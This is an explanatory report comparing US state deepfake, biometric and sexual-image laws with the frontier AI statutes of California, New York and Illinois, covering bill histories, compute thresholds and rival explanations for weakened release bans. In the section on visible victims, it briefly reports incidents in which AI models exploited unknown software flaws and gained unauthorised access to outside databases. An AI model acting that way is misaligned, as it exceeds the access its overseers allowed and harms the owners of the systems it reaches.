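# US state laws on deepfakes and biometrics compared with the frontier AI bills of California, New York and Illinois

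## The two groups of laws and how a state bill becomes law

US state legislatures have written much of the country's law on artificial intelligence, and a large part of it is narrow. A typical statute forbids or sets conditions on one use of the technology, such as making a fake video of a candidate or scanning a customer's face. Since 2024 a few legislatures have also considered bills that cover the few companies building the most capable general-purpose models and address the risk that such a model contributes to mass deaths or enormous damage. California, New York and Illinois now have laws of this kind. California enacted its law only after the governor vetoed an earlier bill, and New York enacted its law only with a rewrite. In both states, the provision that could have kept a model off the market was dropped in the process.

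Election deepfake laws are a clear example of the narrow group. They are use restrictions, meaning laws that forbid or condition a particular use of a technology, whoever built it. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* defines deepfakes as videos, images or audio that AI has generated or altered to portray realistically something that did not occur. Suppose a campaign releases a deepfake video in which its opponent appears to confess to a bribe he never took. In most states with such laws, the campaign may run the video if a label discloses that it is fake, and the labeling requirement usually applies only in the 90 days before an election, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, a July 2026 survey by a firm that tracks state legislation. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) is also a use restriction,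 requiring companies to get consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data.

The other group consists of frontier bills, which are state bills that put duties on the developers of frontier models, those at or near the highest capability, because of catastrophic risk. One example is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. The duty to publish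 the framework is a transparency duty, as are duties to report incidents and disclose test results. Transparency duties do not limit what a company may release.

### Outright bans, conditional bans and duties to publish

States neither banned deepfakes nor refused to ban dangerous models.

None of the frontier bills compared here would have outlawed a capability, for example by forbidding anyone to build a model able to design a pathogen, however well guarded. The final text of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, appears in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It would have forbidden a developer to release a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, the bill's term for mass casualties and comparable disasters. The same clause covered the developer's own use of the model for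 anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later summarised the bill in much the same way. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, similarly bars a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical ...".

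These are conditional release bans. A developer under such a rule may train the model, study it, add safeguards and then release it if the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Neither bill set a numerical threshold for "unreasonable". The developer would have judged the risk first, and a court might later have disagreed if the state's attorney general sued.

A transparency duty is weaker, but it can require more than disclosure. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so a company breaks the law if it releases a model more dangerous than its framework allows. But the company sets that limit itself and may change it, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

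The amended New York text published by the New York State Senate forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, has nearly the same clause. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact people. A developer meets the condition by filing the statement and paying its share of the administrative costs, so neither clause restricts release based on what a model can do.

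Most states did not ban deepfakes either. Of the 31 states that MultiState counted with election deepfake laws, four (Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas) prohibit deceptive fakes even when they are labeled. Many of the others have disclosure laws, which allow the content if it carries a label. A typical narrow law is therefore more like a typical frontier law than the usual contrast implies, since both allow the activity and require someone to disclose something about it. The smaller difference that needs explaining is that some narrow laws contain prohibitions, while none of the frontier bills that became lasting law in these three states prohibits the release of a model on the basis of how dangerous it is.

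### Why the frontier laws count arithmetic

A court can apply an election deepfake law after someone distributes a video, by checking whether the video shows a candidate doing something that never happened. A frontier AI law has to identify which developers owe duties before anything has gone wrong. There is no comparable object to examine at that point, so the law needs a test that a company can apply to itself.

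California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model has broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. One Nvidia A100, a processor widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Reaching 10^26 would take roughly ten thousand A100s running at that speed for a year.

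Heim and Koessler give two main reasons to count operations instead of measuring danger directly. A developer can estimate the count before training starts, whereas tests of what a model can do have to wait until it exists. Outsiders, such as the cloud company that rents out the processors, can also check the count without seeing trade secrets. The count rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. It also roughly tracks capability, because models trained with more computation tend to perform better, and more capable models can do more harm. California's legislature reasoned similarly. SB 53 tells the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to favour ones that a developer can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify.

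The threshold is only a rough guide to risk. Some models above it may be harmless and some below it dangerous, and as training methods improve, the same capability takes less computation. Heim and Koessler accept this and conclude that the threshold should serve only as a first filter, with closer testing to decide what precautions a model needs. The objection has become stronger since they wrote. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that developers now get much of a model's ability from computation spent while it is answering, which a count of training operations misses. Ansari considers the threshold useful for initial screening but insufficient on its own.

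The three states impose basic duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and heavier duties on those developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as first passed also used a monetary threshold, but their main definition applied it to the model, covering only those whose training computation cost more than $100 million. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, published by the law firm Crowell & Moring in July 2026, said that only a handful of models exceeded the 10^26 threshold and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

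### From introduction to signature

In the formal process, a member introduces a bill in one chamber, committees examine and amend it, and the full chamber votes. The other chamber then repeats these steps. Once both have passed the same text, the governor signs or vetoes it. The full chambers' votes, called floor votes, go on the public record, but much of what decides a bill's fate happens outside them.

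California has the best-documented example. Under a decades-old policy, any bill that would cost the state at least $50,000 goes to the "suspense file" of an appropriations committee, which announces twice a year which bills may proceed. CalMatters (2025), a news organisation that covers the state government, watched a Senate committee move 33 bills into the file in 24 minutes and its Assembly counterpart move 82 in under two minutes. Leaders and lobbyists then bargain in private. CalMatters (2025) counted that in May 2025 the Senate committee stopped 29% of the 432 bills on its list and the Assembly committee stopped 35% of 666. Lorena Gonzalez, a former chair of the Assembly committee, rejects the charge of secrecy because anyone can read the committee's cost estimates and comment on them. That is a fair point, but the estimates do not show who wanted a bill stopped. Of the 2,403 California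 bills that died in the session ending in 2024, 25, or about 1%, died because a majority of lawmakers voted "no".

Bills can also leave the suspense file with provisions removed. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Committee Suspense File Hearing* (2026), the results sheet from August 2026, lists some bills as "Hold in committee", which stops them, and others as "Do Pass as Amended", which sends them on with changes. KALW's *'Suspense files' on chopping block in Sacramento* (2026) reported that an antitrust bill came out of that month's round without its private right of action, which would have let injured people sue under the statute themselves. The later floor vote alone would not show such a change.

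The same thing happens without a suspense file. The heading of the RAISE Act records two rounds of committee amendments before the version that the Senate passed. Illinois's SB 315 was introduced in January 2025, but according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology law, the Senate replaced its entire text by floor amendment before passing it on 21 May 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* replaces everything after the opening formula. The legislature finished its work on the bill eight days after the Senate vote. Counting from the bill's introduction would therefore give a badly wrong measure of how long Illinois debated frontier AI.

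Once a bill passes the legislature, the governor can publicly veto it, which kills the bill unless the legislature overrides the veto with a supermajority. New York's governors also have less visible options. They normally have ten days, excluding Sundays, to act on a bill after the legislature delivers it. If a bill is still undecided at the end of the year, they have 30 days, and failing to act in that time is a "pocket veto", as City & State (2024), a New York politics magazine, explained. They can also sign a bill on condition that the legislature changes it afterwards.

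Such a change is called a chapter amendment. The watchdog group Reinvent Albany gives an invented example in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023). The legislature cuts the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but wants to avoid the headlines a veto would bring, so she signs it in return for a promise to pass a second bill setting the limit at $12,000. The governor, the leaders of both chambers and the sponsors negotiate the terms in private, and as far as Reinvent Albany knows, their deal is only a verbal agreement. Both chambers vote on the second bill after the negotiations are over. The original text is the law until the governor signs the second bill.

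The RAISE Act followed this process. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing it with the wording of California's weaker law, and legislators negotiated some of their own provisions back in, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The version she signed in December 2025 still contained the conditional release ban and remained law until she signed its replacement in March 2026.

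For these reasons, floor votes are limited evidence about either group of laws. A lopsided vote may mean that hardly anyone objected, or that the objectors had already got what they wanted. Narrow bills that died in committee left little record, whereas California's governor vetoed SB 1047 publicly. Comparing famous cases therefore tends to make the narrow laws look easier to pass than they were.

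### Timeline, 2008 to 2026

- **2008.** Illinois enacts BIPA.
- **2019.** State lawmakers introduce the first bills to use the word "deepfake", by Ballotpedia's account, and states enact the first election deepfake laws.
- **7 February 2024.** SB 1047 begins its course in the California Senate.
- **September 2024.** Newsom signs two election deepfake bills, AB 2839 and AB 2655, on the 17th. He vetoes SB 1047 on the 29th.
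- **2 October 2024.** A federal judge blocks most of AB 2839.
- **12 June 2025.** The RAISE Act passes the New York Senate, as its sponsor, Gounardes (2025), announced the same day.
- **29 September 2025.** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **19 December 2025.** Hochul signs the RAISE Act. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws a week earlier.
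- **March 2026.** Hochul signs the chapter amendment, S 8828, which MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported on the 27th.
- **6 July 2026.** Governor JB Pritzker signs SB 315 in Chicago, an event covered by Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

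## Explanations offered for the difference, and what each predicts

Politicians, lobbyists and scholars have offered at least six explanations for why some narrow laws contain prohibitions while the frontier laws lost theirs. Nearly all of them fit the best-known case, the veto of SB 1047. A rich industry opposed that bill, the harm it addressed was in the future, the industry was based in the governor's state, and nobody had a reliable test for a safe model. Telling the explanations apart therefore requires comparing what they predict about other bills, particular clauses and the order of events.

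### Organised opposition

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who bears their costs and who benefits. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of the book Wilson edited on the subject, sets out the four combinations. Policies produce interest group politics when both costs and benefits fall on a few identifiable groups, and majoritarian politics when both are spread across the population. They produce client politics when a few people benefit and everyone bears a small cost, and entrepreneurial politics when a few bear the costs and everyone benefits a little. A Stanford University teaching slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, gives closing loopholes as its example of entrepreneurial politics.

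Frontier AI bills would impose costs on a handful of developers, while the whole public would gain a lower chance of catastrophe. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, explain why that favours the smaller group. A single voter has little reason to study a proposal or reward the politician behind it, whereas a firm with a large stake has strong reason to do so and can offer campaign money, fundraising and help with turnout. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the same reasoning to large technology companies.

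An election deepfake law burdens people who would make deceptive videos. They are scattered, have no trade association and can hardly defend themselves in public. The law benefits voters and, more directly, candidates, who include most of the legislators voting on the bill.

Journalists have used this explanation for California in particular. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, according to *California's AI Act Vetoed* in Communications of the ACM.

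There are two objections to this scheme. DeLong cites the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows who will bear the costs and who will benefit. That was partly true of SB 1047. Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill*, notes that the bill would have made the creator of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify, responsible for other people's modified versions. Programmers who relied on Meta's free models feared losing them, so the expected costs extended well beyond a few rich firms. The second objection, from Carrigan and Coglianese, is that industries often lose, as many did to the consumer and environmental movements.

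If organised opposition is the main cause, bills that place a heavier burden on organised firms should meet more resistance, whatever their subject. BIPA binds companies that scan faces, so it should have met sustained lobbying even though it is narrow. An election deepfake bill that regulates social media platforms should meet more opposition than one that binds only campaigns. A narrow law that cost large firms a great deal but passed without organised opposition would be evidence against this explanation.

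### Visible victims and anticipated harm

One explanation is that fake intimate images already have victims who can testify for a bill, while no AI model has yet helped to cause a pandemic. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, draws a similar distinction, taken from an international scientific review. It treats the evidence of harm as established for scams, fake intimate images, bias and privacy violations, and as growing but still unclear for AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems.

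Opponents of SB 1047 relied on the distinction between harms that had occurred and harms that had not. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and seven other groups told Governor Newsom in a joint letter that the harms the bill targeted were "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used a model of the kind it covered to cause mass casualties.

Election deepfakes don't fit this explanation well. California and Texas both passed laws against them before the 2020 election. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) notes that the laws came before deepfakes could become a problem in that election, and attributes the haste to memories of 2016. The explanation could still hold if it requires only a victim whom legislators can easily imagine, since a politician can easily imagine being the target of a fake video. But that looser version is harder to test, because almost any harm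 is easy to imagine once someone has described it well.

The stricter version predicts that laws follow incidents, so frontier laws should grow stronger as incidents accumulate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes incidents in which AI models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. If the states leave the duties in their frontier laws unchanged after such incidents, the absence of victims was probably not what held legislators back.

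### Governors of states that host the industry

Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that SB 1047 was aimed at an industry that was closely tied to California and raising hundreds of billions of dollars. NetChoice and its co-signatories, including the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, appealed to the same tie in a letter warning of harm to a state technology economy without equal.

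This would weigh more on governors than on legislators because a governor answers for jobs and tax revenue across the state, while a legislator can vote for a popular bill and leave the governor to stop it. In an interview in Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi describes states competing for AI investment and both Democrats and Republicans hesitating to restrict the industry. *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig, 2025) suggests that governors may set the direction of state AI policy. Newsom gave different reasons in his veto message. He objected to regulating by model size and warned of "a false sense of security" (Office of the Governor of California, 2024).

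This account predicts that frontier bills lose their strongest clauses when they reach the governor, after the legislature has passed them. It also predicts that a governor will accept more of these clauses if no leading developer is based in the state. Illinois is such a state, so a conditional release ban should have had a better chance there than in California.

Langehennig ranks California and New York among the states with the most professional legislatures, meaning those with more staff, longer sessions and better pay. Such legislatures tend to take on more complex regulation, so a strong frontier bill is more likely to reach a governor in those states.

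### Missing knowledge

If a law bans the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, someone must decide when a risk is unreasonable. But Bommasani and colleagues consider the available tests of frontier models immature and lacking in common standards.

Bommasani and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", a term from the international review. If lawmakers act early, their rules may turn out useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capability may leave no time to respond. Bommasani and colleagues do not conclude that lawmakers must wait for a disaster, since people can know that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. They recommend policies that produce evidence, under the motto "trust but verify". Developers would publish how they manage risk, outsiders would check the claims, and the state would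 collect reports of incidents. Historical cases support outside checks, because tobacco companies suppressed independent research and the energy industry's own files documented climate risks.

In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, presented the rewritten SB 53 as building on this approach. Ziosi and colleagues also treat SB 53 as a first step that should inform later policy. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also argues that mandatory transparency is the right start, but on the grounds that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

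Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave a more political explanation for the same turn to transparency, attributing it partly to the controversy over SB 1047, whose liability provisions the later bills avoided. A sponsor whose bill has just failed has reason to choose disclosure even if he knows exactly which models he would like to stop.

The two explanations predict different things. If lawmakers lacked knowledge, the rules should change as frameworks and incident reports come in, becoming stricter if the reports reveal serious dangers. Sponsors should also have preferred disclosure even where the industry was weak. If states receive alarming reports for years and still require only disclosure, something other than a lack of knowledge is keeping the rules from changing.

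### Courts and Congress

Legal risk gives legislators a reason to weaken a bill they would otherwise support. The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer that a state may not burden that commerce excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Developers offer frontier models nationwide, so one state's rule on release may in practice decide what people in other states can use. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argues that states should police harmful uses within their borders and leave the national AI market to Congress. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose founders had opposed SB 1047, published the paper.

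However, the narrow laws are riskier under the First Amendment, which strongly protects the political speech that election deepfake laws restrict. If fear of litigation drives drafting, legislators would back away from deepfake bans after courts block them, and sponsors of frontier AI bills would drop the clauses that most affect conduct outside the state. If legislators keep passing bans like the ones courts have blocked, that would contradict the explanation.

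The threat of federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, comes from Congress rather than the courts. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues to Congress for preemption, warning of a confusing patchwork of state rules and citing aviation and railroads as industries for which Congress set aside conflicting ones. According to Communications of the ACM, OpenAI had told California that Congress should handle harms to national security. The threat could weaken state bills before any federal law exists, because sponsors may write milder bills to avoid provoking the federal government, and companies may accept a mild state law as a model for a national one. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) expects the Department of Justice, which has a task force that targets state AI laws, to resist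 any binding safety requirement.

If federal opposition explains the difference, bills should weaken after federal threats become credible, and laws on subjects the federal government leaves alone should keep passing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes states settling on published safety frameworks while the federal government opposes their efforts. Testing the explanation requires knowing which came first in each state.

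### Choosing the policy area

Some of these obstacles depend on how a sponsor presents a bill. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a survey of state legislators with four case studies and introduces the term "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is the set of politicians, interest groups and usual arguments around an area such as insurance or criminal justice. AI touches many areas and belongs firmly to none, so a sponsor can attach a bill to whichever is least contested. The term is modelled on "venue shopping", in which campaigners choose between institutions, but here the sponsor chooses what kind of problem AI is taken to be.

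A 2019 Idaho bill addressed software that assesses defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents called the bill a solution in search of a problem. The Republican sponsor then shifted the emphasis to the software's secrecy, and lawmakers removed a requirement to show the software was unbiased. Supporters also tied the bill to the state's wider use of algorithms, citing a lawsuit over Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The bill passed unanimously. The trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, had helped draft it.

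In Colorado, a 2021 bill on algorithms in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. But some Republicans who had opposed it voted for a 2022 bill on facial recognition, which covered schools as well as police.

Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, and none of their cases concerns election deepfakes or frontier models. Their concept of subsystem shopping still suggests a difference between the two groups of bills. Sponsors can present a deepfake bill as a matter of honest elections or personal privacy, while a bill about mass casualties is closer to national security, which opponents can say is not a state's business. If subsystem shopping matters, the same duty should attract different votes when a sponsor moves it to another policy area.

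### Whether narrow laws prepare the way for bans

There are two opposed views of how the groups of laws affect each other. On the precedent view, each narrow law makes the next, stronger one easier to pass. A legislature that has defined "artificial intelligence" once can reuse the definition. Committee members and staff learn the subject, campaigners learn to work together, and regulating AI becomes routine.

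The coalition part of this idea came up after the SB 1047 veto. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Dean Ball discussed a suggestion by the podcaster Rob Wiblin that people worried about extinction might join unions, actors and opponents of disinformation in backing one large bill. One of SB 1047's sponsoring organisations had already done this on a small scale by recruiting more than a hundred members of the actors' union. Ball opposed the alliance and proposed splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency.

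On the substitution view, narrow laws take the place of stronger ones. They let officials claim that they have acted. Newsom, for example, signed 17 AI bills in the month before the veto, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). Narrow laws also support the argument that states should regulate uses rather than models. On this argument, a general-purpose model has countless uses, most of them harmless, and its developer cannot foresee or control them all, so the law should punish the person who does harm. Andrew Ng's *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* calls it a fundamental mistake to regulate technology rather than applications. Lee prefers rules for complete systems, and compares rules for models to trying to prevent terrorism in 1984 by regulating computer chips. A bipartisan US House task force also favoured rules for particular uses in its December 2024 report,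 according to Center Forward (2026).

Existing narrow laws make this argument easier to use, because opponents can point to them as the alternative. NetChoice did this in its letter to Newsom, writing that the legislature had already advanced bills aimed at bad actors.

One reply is that punishment after the event is a poor remedy for mass death, and that there may be no human wrongdoer to punish if a model acts outside human control. Ball agreed with the veto but thought that regulating every use would burden ordinary businesses with too much paperwork. Regulating uses is therefore not necessarily lighter than regulating models.

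Illinois's early law on hiring can support either view. In 2019 both parties backed a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race, and a group of Republicans voted against it. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that Democrats may accept weak rules as a step toward stronger ones, while Republicans may accept them to prevent stronger ones. One Democrat warned that notice alone could help employers justify using the software.

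A correlation between narrow laws and frontier laws would not show whether one helps or hinders the other, because a legislature keen on regulating AI will pass both anyway. Shared wording, sponsors and coalitions would be better evidence that narrow laws help frontier bills, while officials citing narrow laws as a reason to reject frontier bills would suggest that they hinder them.

| Explanation or claim | Prediction | What would contradict it |
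|---|---|---|
| Organised opposition | Resistance follows the burden on organised firms, even for narrow laws | A narrow law costly to large firms passes without a fight |
| Visible victims | Laws follow incidents and strengthen after them | Legislators act before any harm, or do nothing after serious incidents |
| Host-state governors | Governors remove the strongest clauses; states without leading developers keep them | Clauses disappear in the legislature, or equally in Illinois |
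| Missing knowledge | Disclosure comes first, and rules then follow the evidence | Reports reveal serious danger and rules stay the same |
| Legal risk | Drafters drop the clauses most exposed in court | Legislators repeat prohibitions that courts have blocked |
| Federal preemption | Bills weaken once federal threats become credible | Bills weaken before the threats, or strengthen after them |
| Precedent | Frontier bills reuse the wording, sponsors and coalitions of narrow laws | The two groups develop separately |
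| Substitution | Officials cite narrow laws when rejecting frontier bills | Officials who champion narrow laws also back release bans |

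## What the wording of deepfake laws forbids

An election deepfake law has to specify which fakes it covers, what the person spreading one must have known or intended, how close to an election it applies, who can go to court and what the penalty is. States differ so much on these points that the same clip can be a crime in one state and legal in another.

Texas adopted one of the earliest and simplest election deepfake laws. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) makes it an offence to create a deepfake video and cause it to be published or distributed within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The text does not mention labels, so adding one is not in itself a defence. Minnesota's current statute, the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, covers more of the election year and also has no exception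 for labelled fakes. WashU Law's guide, *Regulating AI in Political Media*, reads the Minnesota ban as applying with or without disclosure.

Disclosure laws are more common. The provision in the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law* begins "a person shall not distribute" but exempts media that carry a suitable disclaimer. The Washington State Legislature's *Electioneering Communications* lets a candidate sue the sponsor of a fake but creates no crime, and a sponsor who labeled the fake properly has a defense. California's AB 2355 requires political committees to add the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law.

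Two other California laws of 2024 went further. AB 2839 prohibited anyone from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated election content, and AB 2655 required social media platforms to block it. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) identifies AB 2839 as the only state law of this kind that still applies after the election. Federal courts have since blocked most of AB 2839 and struck down AB 2655.

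### Which fakes count, and what the distributor must intend

Michigan's law covers "materially deceptive media", which is AI-produced content that shows a person saying or doing something that never happened and that a reasonable viewer or listener is likely to believe. Minnesota uses a similar reasonable-person test but does not require AI. It covers any fake that depended substantially on technical means rather than a human impersonator, so a skilled manual edit could break the law in Minnesota but not in Michigan.

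The Texas law covers only video, which leaves out a cloned voice in an automated phone call. Washington's law includes audio and still images, but the fake must give a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" from the one a reasonable person would get from the unaltered original. That test works for a doctored speech, but a clip generated entirely by AI has no original, so a sponsor could argue that the definition does not cover it.

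Michigan also requires the most proof of the distributor's state of mind. The distributor must know that the media is false, intend to harm the candidate, and intend to change votes by deceiving people, and the distribution must be reasonably likely to do both. Minnesota requires only that the distributor knew the item was a deepfake or recklessly disregarded that possibility, and meant to injure a candidate or influence the result. According to MultiState, Minnesota replaced a "reasonable knowledge" standard with the recklessness standard in 2024.

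Texas also requires intent. Its offence consists of both creating the video and causing its distribution, so the wording does not cover someone who only reposts another person's fake. Michigan and Minnesota punish distribution regardless of who made the fake.

### Satire and news

Many state laws expressly exempt satire, but the deepfake provisions in these four states do not. Michigan, Minnesota and Washington protect obvious parody indirectly, because a reasonable person would not take it for real. If satire is convincing enough to fool people, a label protects its maker in Michigan and Washington but not in Minnesota. Texas has no reasonable-person test, so a satirist there would have to argue that he never intended to deceive. The law firm Elias Law Group notes that Michigan's legislature exempted satire and parody from a separate rule on labeling AI-generated political advertisements.

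The laws also treat news organisations unevenly. A broadcaster that shows a fake to expose it would usually lack the intent that Michigan and Minnesota require. Minnesota's only express exception is for broadcasters and cable systems when federal law obliges them to carry a candidate's material. Washington protects outlets more directly by making the sponsor liable. An outlet is liable only if it removes the label or alters the material in a way that turns it into a fake.

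### Enforcement and penalties

A prosecution can take longer than a campaign, so the power to get a quick court order may matter more than the maximum sentence. Minnesota lets the attorney general, county and city attorneys, the person depicted and any candidate likely to be injured seek an order against someone who is about to break the law. Michigan lets a wider group sue, including organisations that represent voters likely to be deceived. But it bars preliminary injunctions, the temporary orders issued while a case is pending, and requires clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the media was false. A Michigan court could therefore easily rule after the vote.

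The criminal penalties are mostly modest for a first offence. Michigan's maximum is 90 days in jail and a $500 fine, and Minnesota's is 90 days and $1,000. Both states allow up to five years in prison for a repeat offence within five years. The Texas offence carries up to one year, according to *Deepfakes in Elections*, a presentation by Underhill and Kuckuk of the National Conference of State Legislatures. In Minnesota, a convicted candidate for state or local office also forfeits the nomination or the office, which a campaign would find harder to accept than a fine. In Washington, the sponsor risks an order to stop, damages and the candidate's legal fees.

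### A fabricated clip posted 40 days before the vote

Suppose a man uses AI to make a realistic video of a candidate for governor pocketing an envelope of cash. He knows she never did this, and he wants her to lose. He posts the video 40 days before the general election.

Texas law does not forbid his first posting, because it came ten days before the start of the statute's window, the last 30 days before the election. The statute would apply if he distributed the video again within that window. A 2025 bill, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2795*, proposed to delete the 30-day limit. Within the window, a label would not automatically protect him, but it could help his defence. The video must have been "created with the intent to deceive", and a prominent notice that it is fake is evidence that he had no such intent.

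Before a general election, Minnesota's ban applies from the start of absentee voting. In 2026 that was 18 September, 46 days before the vote, so a clip posted 40 days before the vote is covered. The ban also applies during the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and during absentee voting before a primary. Minnesota does not require intent to deceive, so a label helps the defence less than in Texas. The poster could argue that nobody would believe a clip marked as fake, but the law contains no labeling rule for him to follow.

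The clip falls well inside Michigan's 90-day window, so posting it is a crime unless it carries a label that is readable, stays on screen for the whole video and is at least as large as most of the other text. If he made the clip by editing real footage, he must also direct viewers to the original.

Washington's deepfake chapter covers only "electioneering communications". The chapter itself names no period, but the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 29B.10.220* limits that term to material published within 60 days of an election. The material must also identify a candidate for state, local or judicial office and have a value or cost of at least $1,000, alone or together with the sponsor's other communications about the same candidate. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission, which regulates campaign spending, now gives the figure as $2,000. At 40 days before the election, the clip falls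 within the period, but if the man spent nothing and posted it to a few hundred followers, its value may be too low to meet the threshold.

| State | Period before a general election | Without a label | With a proper label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 30 days | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |
| Minnesota | From the start of absentee voting | Crime | Crime |
| Michigan | 90 days | Crime | Lawful |
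| Washington | 60 days | Candidate can sue if the clip meets the value threshold | Sponsor has a defence |

In this case, Michigan's law punishes the unlabeled clip and Texas's does not, even though the Texas law sounds stricter because it applies whether or not a clip is labeled. So classifying a law as a prohibition or a disclosure rule gives only a rough idea of how much it forbids.

### Whether disclosure bills pass more easily

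CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, based on a tracker of state AI bills, found that states had enacted disclosure bills more consistently than prohibitions, most of which stalled or failed. It gives no separate counts for the two kinds, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The result also depends on how one classifies the bills. CAID lists South Dakota's SB 164 as a prohibition, while Underhill and Kuckuk list South Dakota among the states that require disclosure. The bill's official title, "An Act to Prohibit the Use of a Deepfake to Influence an Election", may explain the disagreement, since a law can prohibit deepfakes and then exempt labeled ones, as Michigan's does. MultiState counts Oregon among the states where a label does not exempt a deepfake, but Underhill and Kuckuk, like CAID, put it with the disclosure states. CAID also shows no deepfake bills introduced in Michigan, although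 the state's law took effect in February 2024.

The direction of the finding is probably still right. In 2025 Underhill and Kuckuk listed only Minnesota and Texas as having prohibitions tied to a period before an election, compared with about 20 states with disclosure rules. But a count of enacted laws doesn't measure how often each kind of bill succeeds, because legislators may have introduced few prohibitions.

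### Sexual deepfakes

Legislatures have been more willing to ban fake intimate images outright than election deepfakes. Fake intimate images do harm whether or not an election is near, and telling viewers that an image is fake does little for the person in it. In 2023, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 58--H.F.No. 1370* made spreading such images a crime and created a right to sue over it. The same act first made election deepfakes a crime.

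*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reviews 63 state laws from 44 states and finds that the vast majority target individuals who create, request or spread the images. Only five explicitly address companies or others who supply the technology. California, for example, requires social media platforms to give users a way to report the images.

Tennessee and Arkansas also regulate the tools that make the images. Tennessee makes it an offence to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software designed to make them. Arkansas allows its attorney general to sue the provider or developer of an image generator that someone used to make a deepfake, if the company lacked "reasonable safeguards". Ding and colleagues point out that an app built to undress people in photos, but never used, could break Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. The Arkansas standard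 resembles the one in the frontier bills because both depend on whether a developer took reasonable precautions. But the Arkansas standard applies only after someone has made an image, and it does not require the developer to assess the risk before release.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification technology

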